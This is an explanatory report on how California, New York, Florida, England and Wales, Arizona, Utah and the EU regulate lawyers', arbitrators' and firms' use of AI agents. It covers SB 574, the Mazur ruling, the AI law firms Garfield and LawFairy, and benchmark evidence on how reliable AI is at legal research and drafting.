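The legal profession's usual use of "delegate" gives Fraser some support. A comment to Model Rule 5.5 refers to lawyers delegating functions to paraprofessionals and supervising the delegated work. In that usage, a lawyer who reviews a paralegal's draft has still delegated the drafting. If "delegate" means the same in SB 574, a lawyer who reviews an AI tool's draft has also delegated the drafting.

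Holland & Knight interprets the statute much more permissively. Carolino reports that the firm's lawyers think AI can assist with research, drafting, discovery review, correspondence and similar work, while lawyers "remain responsible for the legal judgment and analysis underlying the work product". On this view, a lawyer delegates the practice of law only by giving up that judgment.

The dispute with the hotel offers three tasks on which to compare the readings.

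An AI tool drafts the claim document, and a lawyer rewrites two paragraphs, verifies each authority, discloses the use of AI and files it. Under Fraser's reading, the lawyer has probably broken the law, because preparing a legal document is part of practising law and the lawyer let AI do it, whereas under Holland & Knight's reading the lawyer has done what the statute requires. The rest of the statute strongly supports Holland & Knight's reading here. It requires lawyers to verify the citations in AI output and to tell the court when they used AI in a document, which would make little sense if using AI to prepare the document were already illegal.

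Suppose a tool reads the file, picks a court form and fills it in. If a lawyer checks that the form is the right one, Holland & Knight's reading allows this, but Fraser's probably doesn't, given the case about software. If only a clerk checks the form, and only for empty boxes, the firm has a problem even under Holland & Knight's reading, because no lawyer has made the legal choice.

An AI agent exchanges offers with the hotel overnight for the supplier, which has set a floor of $32,000, and a lawyer reads the log at nine the next morning. Holland & Knight includes correspondence among the tasks AI can assist with, but deciding whether to drop from $36,000 to $34,000 is different from wording a message. The floor settles what the supplier will accept but leaves the tactics to the lawyer, who was asleep during the negotiation. The lawyer's firm could argue that haggling over an invoice is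 commercial and not legal work, but that argument is weak when the hotel has a counterclaim for its lost banquet, because the value of each offer depends on whether the counterclaim would succeed. Both readings probably forbid this kind of negotiation.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about work that a lawyer reviews. Holland & Knight has the better reading of the statute, mainly because Fraser's reading would leave the conditions on assisted work with very little to apply to. But Fraser is right that the legislature didn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law". It is therefore unclear how much a lawyer has to contribute before delegation becomes assistance, and a lawyer who approves forty drafts in a minute may still be delegating.

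The California governor's press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the law as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work" to AI, and gives writing briefs and exercising legal judgment as examples. The word "fully" supports the permissive reading, though it isn't in the statute. The mention of briefs gives Fraser slight support, because it shows that the governor's office regards drafting as core legal work. A press release carries little weight in court.

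Other lawyers expect the ban to change little. Farella Braun + Martel, a San Francisco law firm, doubts predictions of a "sea change" in how lawyers use AI. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules, according to Holland & Hart, another law firm. The firm replies that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce than a patchwork of court rules and opinions. Stacy is probably right about the ban itself, if the permissive reading prevails, but the duty to disclose AI use in every court document and the confidentiality rule without a consent exception do add to the existing ethics rules.

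A court may also have to decide whether the legislature had the power to pass the ban. Fraser points out that in California the Supreme Court issues the conduct rules for lawyers, and asks whether the legislature may regulate how lawyers use AI or only protect consumers from its effects. The question could arise once the State Bar or a judge tries to enforce the ban, in January 2027 at the earliest.

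### New York's guidelines and Florida's proposed opinion

The New York State Bar Association, a voluntary body, approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 31 October 2026. The title of Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", matches the idea of an action right because it singles out systems by what someone has authorised them to do. The guideline is among those on supervision, directly after one on nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, while a separate guideline, 2A, covers the client's authority. A New York firm that lets an agent send offers should consult both, since the lawyer must supervise the agent and the client must have approved the terms.

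Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article from a software vendor, notes that the document doesn't amend New York's conduct rules. The document explains how bar leaders expect lawyers' existing duties to apply when AI agents work on a case, so Guideline 9E has roughly the force of an ABA opinion.

Florida's proposal is more categorical. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that under a proposed advisory opinion, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial. If the hotel's manager testified about the two failed ovens, the supplier's lawyer could presumably use AI to prepare questions but would have to ask them in person. This limit makes sense because a lawyer taking a deposition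 has to notice when a witness avoids a question and decide at once whether to press, and may not get another chance to question the witness.

The ban on negotiating claims is simpler to apply than California's ban on delegating the practice of law, because it doesn't require a definition of the practice of law. It also goes further than Opinion 512, which advised lawyers not to rely on generative AI alone to negotiate. The ban leaves some doubt about standing instructions. If the lawyer approves three counter-offers in advance and the agent sends the next one each time the hotel refuses, the lawyer has arguably done the negotiating. But the agent still has to recognise a refusal, and some replies, such as "we might manage $33,000 if you replace the ovens", are not quite refusals.

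The Florida draft also covers risks from tasks that don't look like legal work. In its example, an agent with broad access manages a lawyer's calendar by assigning other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record meetings, notify invitees and propose agendas. Recording a meeting can capture a confidential conversation, and a notice to the wrong person can reveal that the client is planning to sue. The draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. It also recommends warning clients that what they type into an outside AI service may not be protected by lawyer-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice from being used as evidence.

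As of 3 December 2026, the Florida Bar's ethics review committee was due to vote on the draft the following week. If the committee approves it, the bar's board of governors would probably take the final vote in spring 2027.

Even if the Florida Bar adopts the opinion, its "never" on letting an agent negotiate would be only advice. The bar's previous AI opinion, 24-1, is advisory, and RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the bar's position that such an opinion is not a basis for action by its grievance committees. Florida has a firmer rule, but it is much narrower. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a lawyer who signs a court paper in Florida now represents that they have verified its legal authorities, including any produced by AI.

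### Arbitrators and judges

When a lawyer's AI tool makes an error, the opposing side may catch it. An arbitrator or judge who relies on AI has no opponent to catch errors, and the parties may not even know that AI was used. SB 574 is therefore stricter with arbitrators than with lawyers. Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record (the evidence and arguments in the case) unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

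The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, opposed the bill. In 2025 it introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes, which parties can choose to use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoting press coverage, says the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions to predict how a human arbitrator would have ruled. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive and a former chief justice of Michigan, reported many requests. The AAA began with disputes argued entirely in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews the system's draft award, can change it and signs it.

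A human signature may not be enough to allow the AAA's AI Arbitrator in California. Reed Smith concluded that the January version of the bill would keep it out of arbitrations based in the state. That version also barred arbitrators from using AI to replace their own analysis, but the legislature later deleted several such prohibitions. The AAA could argue that the deletions made the law more permissive. The committee's analysis suggests otherwise, because it had treated the terms in the longer list as synonyms for "delegate". On that reading, removing them changed nothing.

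Compliance with the ban probably depends most on what the human arbitrator does before signing. Suppose a builder and a homeowner disagree about a cracked foundation. If the system weighs the two engineers' reports and the arbitrator reads only its draft award, the system has done part of the deciding, which the words "any part" seem to cover. An arbitrator who reads both reports and reaches a view before comparing it with the draft has a much better case for having complied. But that arbitrator saves less time, and speed is a large part of the product's appeal. The parties' consent may not help, because the ban has no exception for it.

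The legislature also removed a requirement that arbitrators take responsibility for the whole award regardless of their use of AI. GovBuddy's summary of the bill still lists this requirement, but the enacted text beneath it does not. The statute does not specify what should happen to an award if an arbitrator breaks the ban. The losing party could ask a court to set the award aside, but would first have to find out how the arbitrator used the tool.

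SB 574 requires far less of judges. An earlier version would have made them disclose any use of generative AI to research or draft a decision. The final version only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to revisit its existing standard on the subject, and drops a plan to repeat that review every two years. The standard advises judges to verify AI material, protect confidential information and consider telling the public when they use AI. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* notes that a rule of court also requires California's courts to set policies on the use of AI by judges and staff. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges from a company called Learned Hand, and at least nine other states have their own pilots. It is a little odd that judges are subject mainly to a standard and a local policy while arbitrators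 face a statutory ban on delegation, since parties can choose their arbitrator but not their judge.

The European Union, by contrast, regulates the tool as well as the person using it. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, are also high-risk. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it. The court using it must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The category excludes systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments. It also excludes a law firm's own drafting tool, because the firm is not a judicial authority.

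The EU AI Act does not expressly prohibit an AI system from deciding a case. A recital in its explanatory introduction states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but recitals do not create obligations by themselves. The binding parts require that a person be able to oversee and overrule the system, but they do not prevent a judge from nearly always agreeing with it. California's rule for arbitrators is stricter as written, since it forbids delegating any part of the decision to AI. The European approach may be easier to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a product's design but cannot readily observe how an arbitrator reached a conclusion.

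These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a court buying such a tool needs to check which date applies.

### The rules by act and legal force

The table lists the main restrictions. Lawyers in these places still have their ordinary duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision.

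| Act | Jurisdiction | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a document or communicating with a court | California | An agent may not do it without a lawyer's review and approval | State Bar guidance, May 2026 |
| Sending client information outside the firm | California | An agent may not do it without safeguards and human review | State Bar guidance, May 2026 |
| Practising law | California | A lawyer may not delegate it to generative AI | Statute, from 1 January 2027 |
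| Citing authority in a court paper | California | A responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation | Statute, from 1 January 2027 |
| Citing authority in a court paper | Florida | The lawyer's signature represents that the lawyer verified it | Adopted rule |
| Taking depositions or negotiating claims | Florida | An agent should never do it | Proposed advisory opinion, committee vote due in December 2026 |
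| Acting with a lawyer's authorisation | New York | Guideline 9E treats it as a matter of supervision | Bar association guidance, 31 October 2026 |
| Deciding an arbitration | California | An arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision to generative AI | Statute, from 1 January 2027 |
| Helping a judge or arbitrator apply the law | European Union | Allowed, if people can oversee and override the system | Regulation, original start date 2 August 2026, postponement to December 2027 proposed |

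## Can a law firm run cases mainly by AI?

England and Wales has no counterpart to California's ban on delegating the practice of law to AI. Its main restriction is the Legal Services Act 2007, which reserves six legal activities for people whom a regulator has authorised or the Act exempts. One of them is the **conduct of litigation**, the formal running of a court case. Anyone who does this without being entitled to can go to prison for up to two years. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal decided how much of this work a solicitor may leave to an employee who isn't authorised. The ruling concerned a human employee, but it is the best available guide to how much a firm may leave to software.

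### The Mazur case

The case, usually cited as *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, began when Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys more than £50,000 in fees, according to the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). The firm hired a second firm to recover the money. Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim and submitted it through the court's online system, although he had no practising certificate. A solicitor supervised him, discussing individual cases regularly and meeting him every month. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that Middleton was conducting litigation unlawfully.

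In 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The Law Society and the SRA had told the judge that this was the law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks* (2026), the ruling was a serious problem for firms with many small claims, which typically use unqualified staff on them to keep costs down. Many members of the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) do litigation work without being authorised to conduct it, and CILEX appealed.

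The Law Society at first told the Court of Appeal that a solicitor had to approve the documents in every case before an unauthorised colleague started it, even if the time limit was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The SRA then suggested that a firm with rigorous controls could start simple debt claims without a solicitor seeing every document, and the Law Society adopted this position too. Miller and Nelson (2026), who acted for CILEX, argue in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* that accepting this exception conceded the case. They reason that if a clerk may start a claim that no solicitor has seen, this can only be lawful because the solicitor remains responsible for it.

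The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on 31 March 2026. It held that "conduct of litigation" refers to tasks, such as issuing a claim or serving documents on the other side, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and be responsible for them. When a clerk issues a claim for a solicitor, the solicitor is therefore the one carrying on the litigation, and the clerk commits no offence. The court relied partly on the fact that solicitors had delegated such work to unqualified clerks since Victorian times and nothing suggested that Parliament meant to stop them in 2007.

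The solicitor must still have proper arrangements for direction, supervision and control. How strict they need to be depends on the work. Some tasks will need approval beforehand, but for routine ones the Court of Appeal thought regular meetings and checking a sample of the clerk's work might be enough. It left the details to the regulators.

Lady Justice Andrews agreed, but added a caution. She wrote that the question in each case is whether the unauthorised person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If a solicitor's name is on the file but a clerk really runs the case, the clerk commits an offence, however good the supervision policy looks.

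The judgment helps only where there is an authorised lawyer to delegate the work. People may conduct their own cases, but they can't pass that right to an unauthorised third party. The third party may deliver their documents, as a postal worker does, but may not take responsibility for a formal step.

The court declined to give a full list of the tasks that count as conduct of litigation. The table applies the court's decision to the dispute over the ovens, as if the supplier had sued the hotel in England.

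| Task | Conduct of litigation? |
|---|---|
| Send the letter demanding payment | Unlikely |
| Advise on the hotel's counterclaim | Unlikely |
| Exchange letters with the hotel's lawyer | Unlikely |
| Collect the repair records | Unlikely |
| Prepare a witness statement | Unclear, because High Court judges have disagreed |
| Issue the claim | Yes |
| Serve the particulars of the claim on the hotel | Yes |

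The "unlikely" entries come from a list that the Law Society supplied and nobody challenged, so a later court could take a different view. If the entries are right, an AI tool could do most of the work in an English dispute without performing any reserved task. Reserved tasks become possible for an agent once it has the right to use the court's portal or serve documents. Other laws may apply before then. For example, a business that handles certain compensation claims may need authorisation from the financial regulator.

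### Does the reasoning reach software?

The offence in the Act applies to a "person". Philip Young, founder of the AI law firm Garfield, used this to explain why *Mazur* did not trouble him. He wrote that Garfield's software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so cannot conduct litigation in the statutory sense (quoted in Legal Futures, *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*).

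Young is right that a program can't commit the offence, but that doesn't settle who is conducting the litigation. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on 17 August, states that AI has no separate legal personality. A company is a legal person, however, and so is whoever operates the software. Suppose a technology company's agent decides what to plead, issues the claim and serves it, while a solicitor merely lets the company put their name on the file. The company could then be conducting the litigation, which would require authorisation.

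*Mazur* itself supports a better argument for an AI law firm. If a solicitor may let an experienced clerk issue a routine debt claim without seeing it first, it is hard to find anything in the Act that stops the solicitor from using software to do the same. A court may have to decide whether the solicitor or the clerk was in charge, but when the firm runs the software itself, the solicitor is the obvious candidate.

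There are reasons to hesitate. The court's history was about delegation to staff, and Parliament had no comparable practice of delegating to AI in mind in 2007. The Act also lets regulators make rules for a firm's unauthorised employees, which they can't do for a language model. Regular meetings, one of the two methods the court mentioned for routine work, have no real equivalent for software, so a firm would have to rely more on sampling and logs.

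Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee and runs a legal technology company, points out that the Act does not say when an AI system stops being a tool and begins to determine the litigation. If the system picks the next step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing "with only nominal review", the named solicitor may just be taking responsibility for a process that somebody or something else controls. Datoo compares this lawyer to a fuse, which is there to fail when something goes wrong, not to direct the current.

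The court's test supports Datoo's concern because it requires direction and control as well as responsibility. A solicitor who accepts the blame for a thousand claims without knowing how the system chooses among them has responsibility but not direction or control. The consequences are less clear. If the software belongs to the solicitor's own firm, there may be no unauthorised person to prosecute, and discipline for poor supervision seems more likely. The reasoning in *Mazur* probably extends to software, but the Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point.

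### What the regulator now expects

New Law Journal's *Mind your responsibilities post Mazur* reports that the Law Society updated its practice note on *Mazur* on 13 April 2026, as an interpretation for solicitors to use until the SRA issued guidance. The SRA issued its guidance on 12 June. The two-paragraph passage on AI in the SRA's *Effective supervision* asks for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI output and requires an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility. It doesn't say whether the review must come before a claim goes out.

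The guidance on supervising people is more detailed, and a firm could apply much of it to an agent. Under this guidance, a solicitor can direct a case either by giving instructions for each matter or by setting up a clear process for standard work and requiring staff to escalate anything unusual. For low-risk, standardised work, the supervisor may need to see only a small sample, but it should include work that the supervisee did not ask them to review. Reading only the cases an AI agent escalates would therefore not be enough, since the agent may fail to recognise unusual ones.

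Two fictional case studies in the guidance describe errors that an AI agent working from a faulty instruction could easily make. In the first, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on new leases. The developer changes its standard terms, nobody updates the template, and the partner doesn't check the advice before it goes out, so the error lasts for more than five years. In the second, a claims firm sends large numbers of identical letters without taking account of information it already holds. The firms receive fines of £15,000 and £30,000 respectively.

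The SRA also lists signs that an unauthorised person has taken over a case: making substantive decisions about the proceedings, determining strategy, or dealing with the court or other parties as if responsible for the litigation. An AI agent that fills in the supplier's claim form from a checklist does none of these, but one that decides by itself how to answer the hotel's counterclaim does the first two. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, firms may use AI to support supervision, provided an authorised individual stays accountable for the process.

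So far, the regulator's reported concerns are mostly about simpler failures than an AI agent acting out of control. According to the New Law Journal, it received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and its open investigations involve inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality.

### Garfield and LawFairy

Garfield is the clearest test of an AI-run firm in England. Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, and the SRA authorised it in May 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. It recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, so the supplier's $40,000 invoice would be too large for it.

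Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a claim proceeds through Garfield. The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor appears solvent, and advises whether there is a claim. The user chooses either a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and reviews the facts in the letter before it is sent. The letter tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI service. If the debtor replies, the system assesses the reasons given, asks the user for any missing information and drafts a response. It can also issue the claim, apply for judgment if the debtor never answers, and prepare the documents for trial.

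Garfield takes a step only with the client's approval, according to the SRA, and it cannot propose case law, which removes the best-known source of hallucinations. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. When he responded to *Mazur*, Young said that a qualified solicitor, then Young himself, also checked each document before it was sent.

The two checks catch different errors. A plumber who uses Garfield knows whether the customer paid, but probably can't tell whether the claim form sets out the contract properly. Young can judge the form, but relies on the plumber to say whether the customer paid. A firm that kept only the client's approval would have every step approved in advance, but without legal review.

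Young planned from the start to replace the full check with risk-based sampling once the results were good enough. The client would still approve each step, but a solicitor would see only some of the documents, possibly after they had been sent. *Mazur* seems to allow this. The SRA gave simple debt claims as an example of cases that could start without a solicitor seeing every document. Young has mentioned housing disrepair claims as a possible next area for Garfield. Sampling would be harder to defend there because the facts vary more and a tenant may have more to lose than a business with an unpaid invoice.

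By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims on the platform, and Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to the firm's figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. That is roughly £800 per claim started, a sum many businesses would otherwise write off. The figures don't include how many claims failed or how often a solicitor had to correct a document, which would be more useful for deciding whether sampling is safe.

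Garfield has also won a trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, sued a client for £7,000 in unpaid fees and won at Wandsworth County Court. The system prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, and helped draft four witness statements. A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case, which depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. The result is good evidence that the system can prepare a contested small claim to a usable standard. It is weaker evidence that the system could do without lawyers, because a barrister took over at trial, where the other side could respond directly.

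The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026, initially for immigration law. Sources disagree about whether it uses AI. Thomas (2026) writes in *Future of law* that it delivers its services entirely through AI, while Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that it follows fixed decision pathways and does not generate text by prediction. The SRA's definition of AI covers technology whose outputs nobody explicitly programmed in advance, which supports Legal Futures' description of the firm as non-AI. A lawyer can check a fixed pathway once and rely on it until the law changes, but the pathway may not cover a visa applicant whose circumstances its designers did not foresee.

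LawFairy's structure also shows why the "not a person" argument resolves little. According to The Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*, the firm that serves clients is regulated, but a separate company that develops and licenses the technology is not. If the two companies took on litigation, the regulated firm would have to direct it.

### AI-first firms in the United States

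American law restricts legal work more broadly than English law. Each state bars the **unauthorised practice of law**, and the practice of law usually includes advising a particular person on their legal position. In England, anyone may give such advice. Model Rule 5.5 also forbids lawyers to help others break the ban. Under Model Rule 5.4, people who aren't lawyers generally can't own a share of a law firm, so a start-up with outside investors, such as Garfield, could not be a law firm in most states.

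Arizona's Supreme Court removed the barrier to nonlawyer ownership of law firms in 2020. It has since licensed "alternative business structures", which are law firms that may have nonlawyer owners. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the state had approved more than 150 applications by April 2026. The scheme does not license software to practise law, and each firm needs a compliance lawyer, who takes part in the licence application (Holland & Knight, 2025).

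Eudia Counsel, one of the AI-first firms in the scheme, received approval in June 2025. According to Eudia (2025), it combines its parent company's AI with human lawyers and concentrates on contracts and on checking companies before a merger. A lawyer can correct most of this work before anyone relies on it, so the firm is a poor test of whether AI can run a court case. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) describes a similar model, the "full AI law firm", in which a platform generates routine work and qualified lawyers oversee the output.

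Arizona's licence conditions can require review of a firm without requiring review of each act. In June 2026 the state's licensing committee recommended approving Casium Legal on condition that its compliance lawyer audit its internal policies and procedures twice a year, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of Casium Legal, LLC* (2026). Such an audit might reveal that a firm has no rule for escalating unusual cases, but it would probably miss a wrong date in one client's form. The firm's lawyers must catch that error under their ordinary duties, which include supervising nonlawyer assistance.

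Arizona tightened the scheme in March 2026. Licensed firms must now provide legal services themselves, rather than only refer clients elsewhere, and must do some of their work for people in Arizona (Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026)). The Washington Times reports that Washington's bar has approved a pilot of nonlawyer ownership, while California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have pushed back against such ownership. An Arizona licence is therefore not enough to run a national AI law firm. In California, SB 574's ban on delegation would also apply to such a firm's lawyers.

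Utah has gone further than Arizona, whose scheme keeps a lawyer inside the firm, by making it possible for providers without a law licence, including software companies, to give legal help. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved businesses may offer services that the ordinary rules forbid. The court can also allow nonlawyer owners. Applicants are graded by the risk to consumers, and software that works without a lawyer's involvement is at the high end. Utah can permit a service in which no lawyer reviews individual answers, relying instead on restrictions on the service and monitoring of complaints.

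### Chatbots without a law firm

Many people who use AI for a legal problem ask a general chatbot and never consult a licensed firm, so no lawyer reviews the answer. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the company behind the chatbot is then practising law without a licence.

An early enforcement case concerned advertising claims rather than whether a firm can run cases mainly by AI. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, finalised an order requiring it to pay $193,000. The agency complained that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims about the product. A company could comply with that order by advertising more carefully, without adding a lawyer.

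In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer had to respond to the court papers she filed. OpenAI's position is easier to defend than that of a law firm running cases mainly by AI, because the woman chose what to ask and what to file. But ChatGPT can tailor its advice to one person's dispute, which is close to the core of what many states reserve for lawyers.

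A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, proposed making a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not protect the owner from liability.

The woman's use of a chatbot would have been easier to defend in England, at least under the Legal Services Act, because legal advice is not a reserved activity and she was entitled to conduct her own case. That would change if she authorised an AI company's agent to issue and serve the claim for her. With no solicitor to delegate those tasks, the company would have to show that it was acting like the postal worker, which would be difficult if its agent had decided what the claim should contain.

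## How reliable is AI at legal work now?

A solicitor who plans to check only a sample of an AI tool's work, as Garfield's founder does, needs to know how often the rest will be wrong. The error rate depends heavily on the task. The best models of late 2026 answer almost nine in ten short legal questions correctly, but they complete only about a quarter of long assignments without missing something the graders required.

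### Short questions

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs several for law. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.6%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The top score on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), a set of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, was 75.4%. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how lawyers would do on the same questions.

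Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study, put 200 US legal research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half the marks, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

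The comparison probably favours the AI products somewhat. Vendors could withdraw a product before publication, so some bad results might not have been published. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for leaving out points they thought unnecessary. But the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and these two problems are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

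In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers still beat the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. That result is almost two years old and may not hold for current models.

These studies tested AI working alone. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) tested it as an aid in a randomised trial. Law students did six legal tasks with a legal research product, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks and generally improved their work. Students who used o1-preview also handed in some hallucinations, while those who used the research product handed in about as many as students without AI. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a person who remains in charge of the work, but it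 can't show how AI would perform without that person.

### Long assignments

The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that Opinion 512 cited come from Magesh and colleagues' study of 2024 products. The rates include answers that cited a real case for something it didn't support, as well as answers that invented cases.

Newer tests measure whether an agent can produce a complete answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising US lawyers. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer passed only if it met all of the lawyers' criteria for that question, 9.4 on average, and its links led to the authorities it cited. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks. Another AI model graded the answers, after a trial in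 which it agreed with a panel of three lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

By August, Claude Opus 5 had raised the top score to 55.3%, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). The August figures seem to cover only the 208 questions in the test set, so the 12-point improvement is approximate.

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark for the work that comes after research. An agent receives a folder of documents and has to produce finished work, such as a report telling a deal team which of a company's contracts restrict a change of ownership. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) used all-or-nothing grading, in which an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on 19 November in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 unpublished tasks from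 this benchmark. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks.

The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, is stricter. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The top score is 20.8%, by a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra configured for legal work. In July the best model scored 14.2% on an earlier version of the test, though Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two directly.

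Neither of these leaderboards includes lawyers, who would surely miss some of the criteria too. The 73% of the work that didn't pass may still be useful. If a lawyer will read the draft anyway, a tool that gets 96% of the points right saves a lot of time. If an agent will send the draft itself, the 27% pass rate is more relevant, because nobody will add the missing point.

Many of the missing points are important. Drozdov and colleagues had the lawyers mark which criteria were central to the legal conclusion, and the models missed at least one of those on 29.5% of questions.

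A high score on short questions is a poor guide to how well a model handles long assignments. Claude Fable 5 leads LegalBench, which uses short questions, but its successor, Fable 5.2, passed only 5.0% of the long tasks in Vals AI's version of Harvey's test. A firm that wants an agent for debt claims would learn more by testing the agent on 50 of the firm's own closed files.

### Four kinds of error

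Suppose the supplier's lawyer asks an AI agent whether the hotel can recover the $9,000 it lost on the banquet. The agent could invent a case or misread a real one. It could also miss a fact that changes the answer, or get the law and facts right but emphasize the wrong points.

**Invented authority** has become much less common in systems that look up their sources. Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of the runs they graded met every criterion but failed the check on sources, some only because of a broken link. The best OpenAI models in Artificial Analysis's test averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. That test compares the work with the documents supplied, so the count includes invented facts as well as invented law.

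Other systems hallucinate much more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, even though it met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other system in the top 15. A checklist of required points won't detect false points that the model added, so a firm should test for both missing and false points.

The number of fake citations reaching courts can rise even as AI tools produce them less often, because far more people now use the tools. Vals AI counted over 370 reported instances worldwide in which practitioners filed AI-assisted papers with invented citations or wrong analysis. By the following summer, the count in the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 574 was 1,641. The two counts use different definitions, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. David Howorth of the legal software company Avvoka told the Law Gazette that fake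 citations are "the most obvious kind of AI error", since a cited rule either exists or doesn't.

**Misreading real authority** remains a serious problem, most visibly when a question requires combining several sources, for example when two appeal courts have taken different views on lost profits. Drozdov and colleagues found a pooled pass rate across all 13 models of 20.4% on questions of this type and 29.9% on the others. Longer lists of criteria did not explain the difference. In the August results, Vals AI found that every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on such questions. Newer models have therefore improved on these questions without closing the gap. Working links do not protect against this error, because the agent may have cited both appeal decisions accurately and still drawn the wrong rule from them.

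**Missing facts** are harder to measure because a benchmark question normally contains every fact the answer needs. In a real dispute, the decisive fact may be a phone call in which the supplier's sales manager promised the ovens would work for the banquet. If nobody wrote that down, an agent can read the whole file and still give the wrong advice, whereas a good lawyer would ask the sales manager. *PLawBench* (2026) includes a task on clarifying key facts, but Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure when agents ask for clarification or defer to a person. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether such errors have become rarer.

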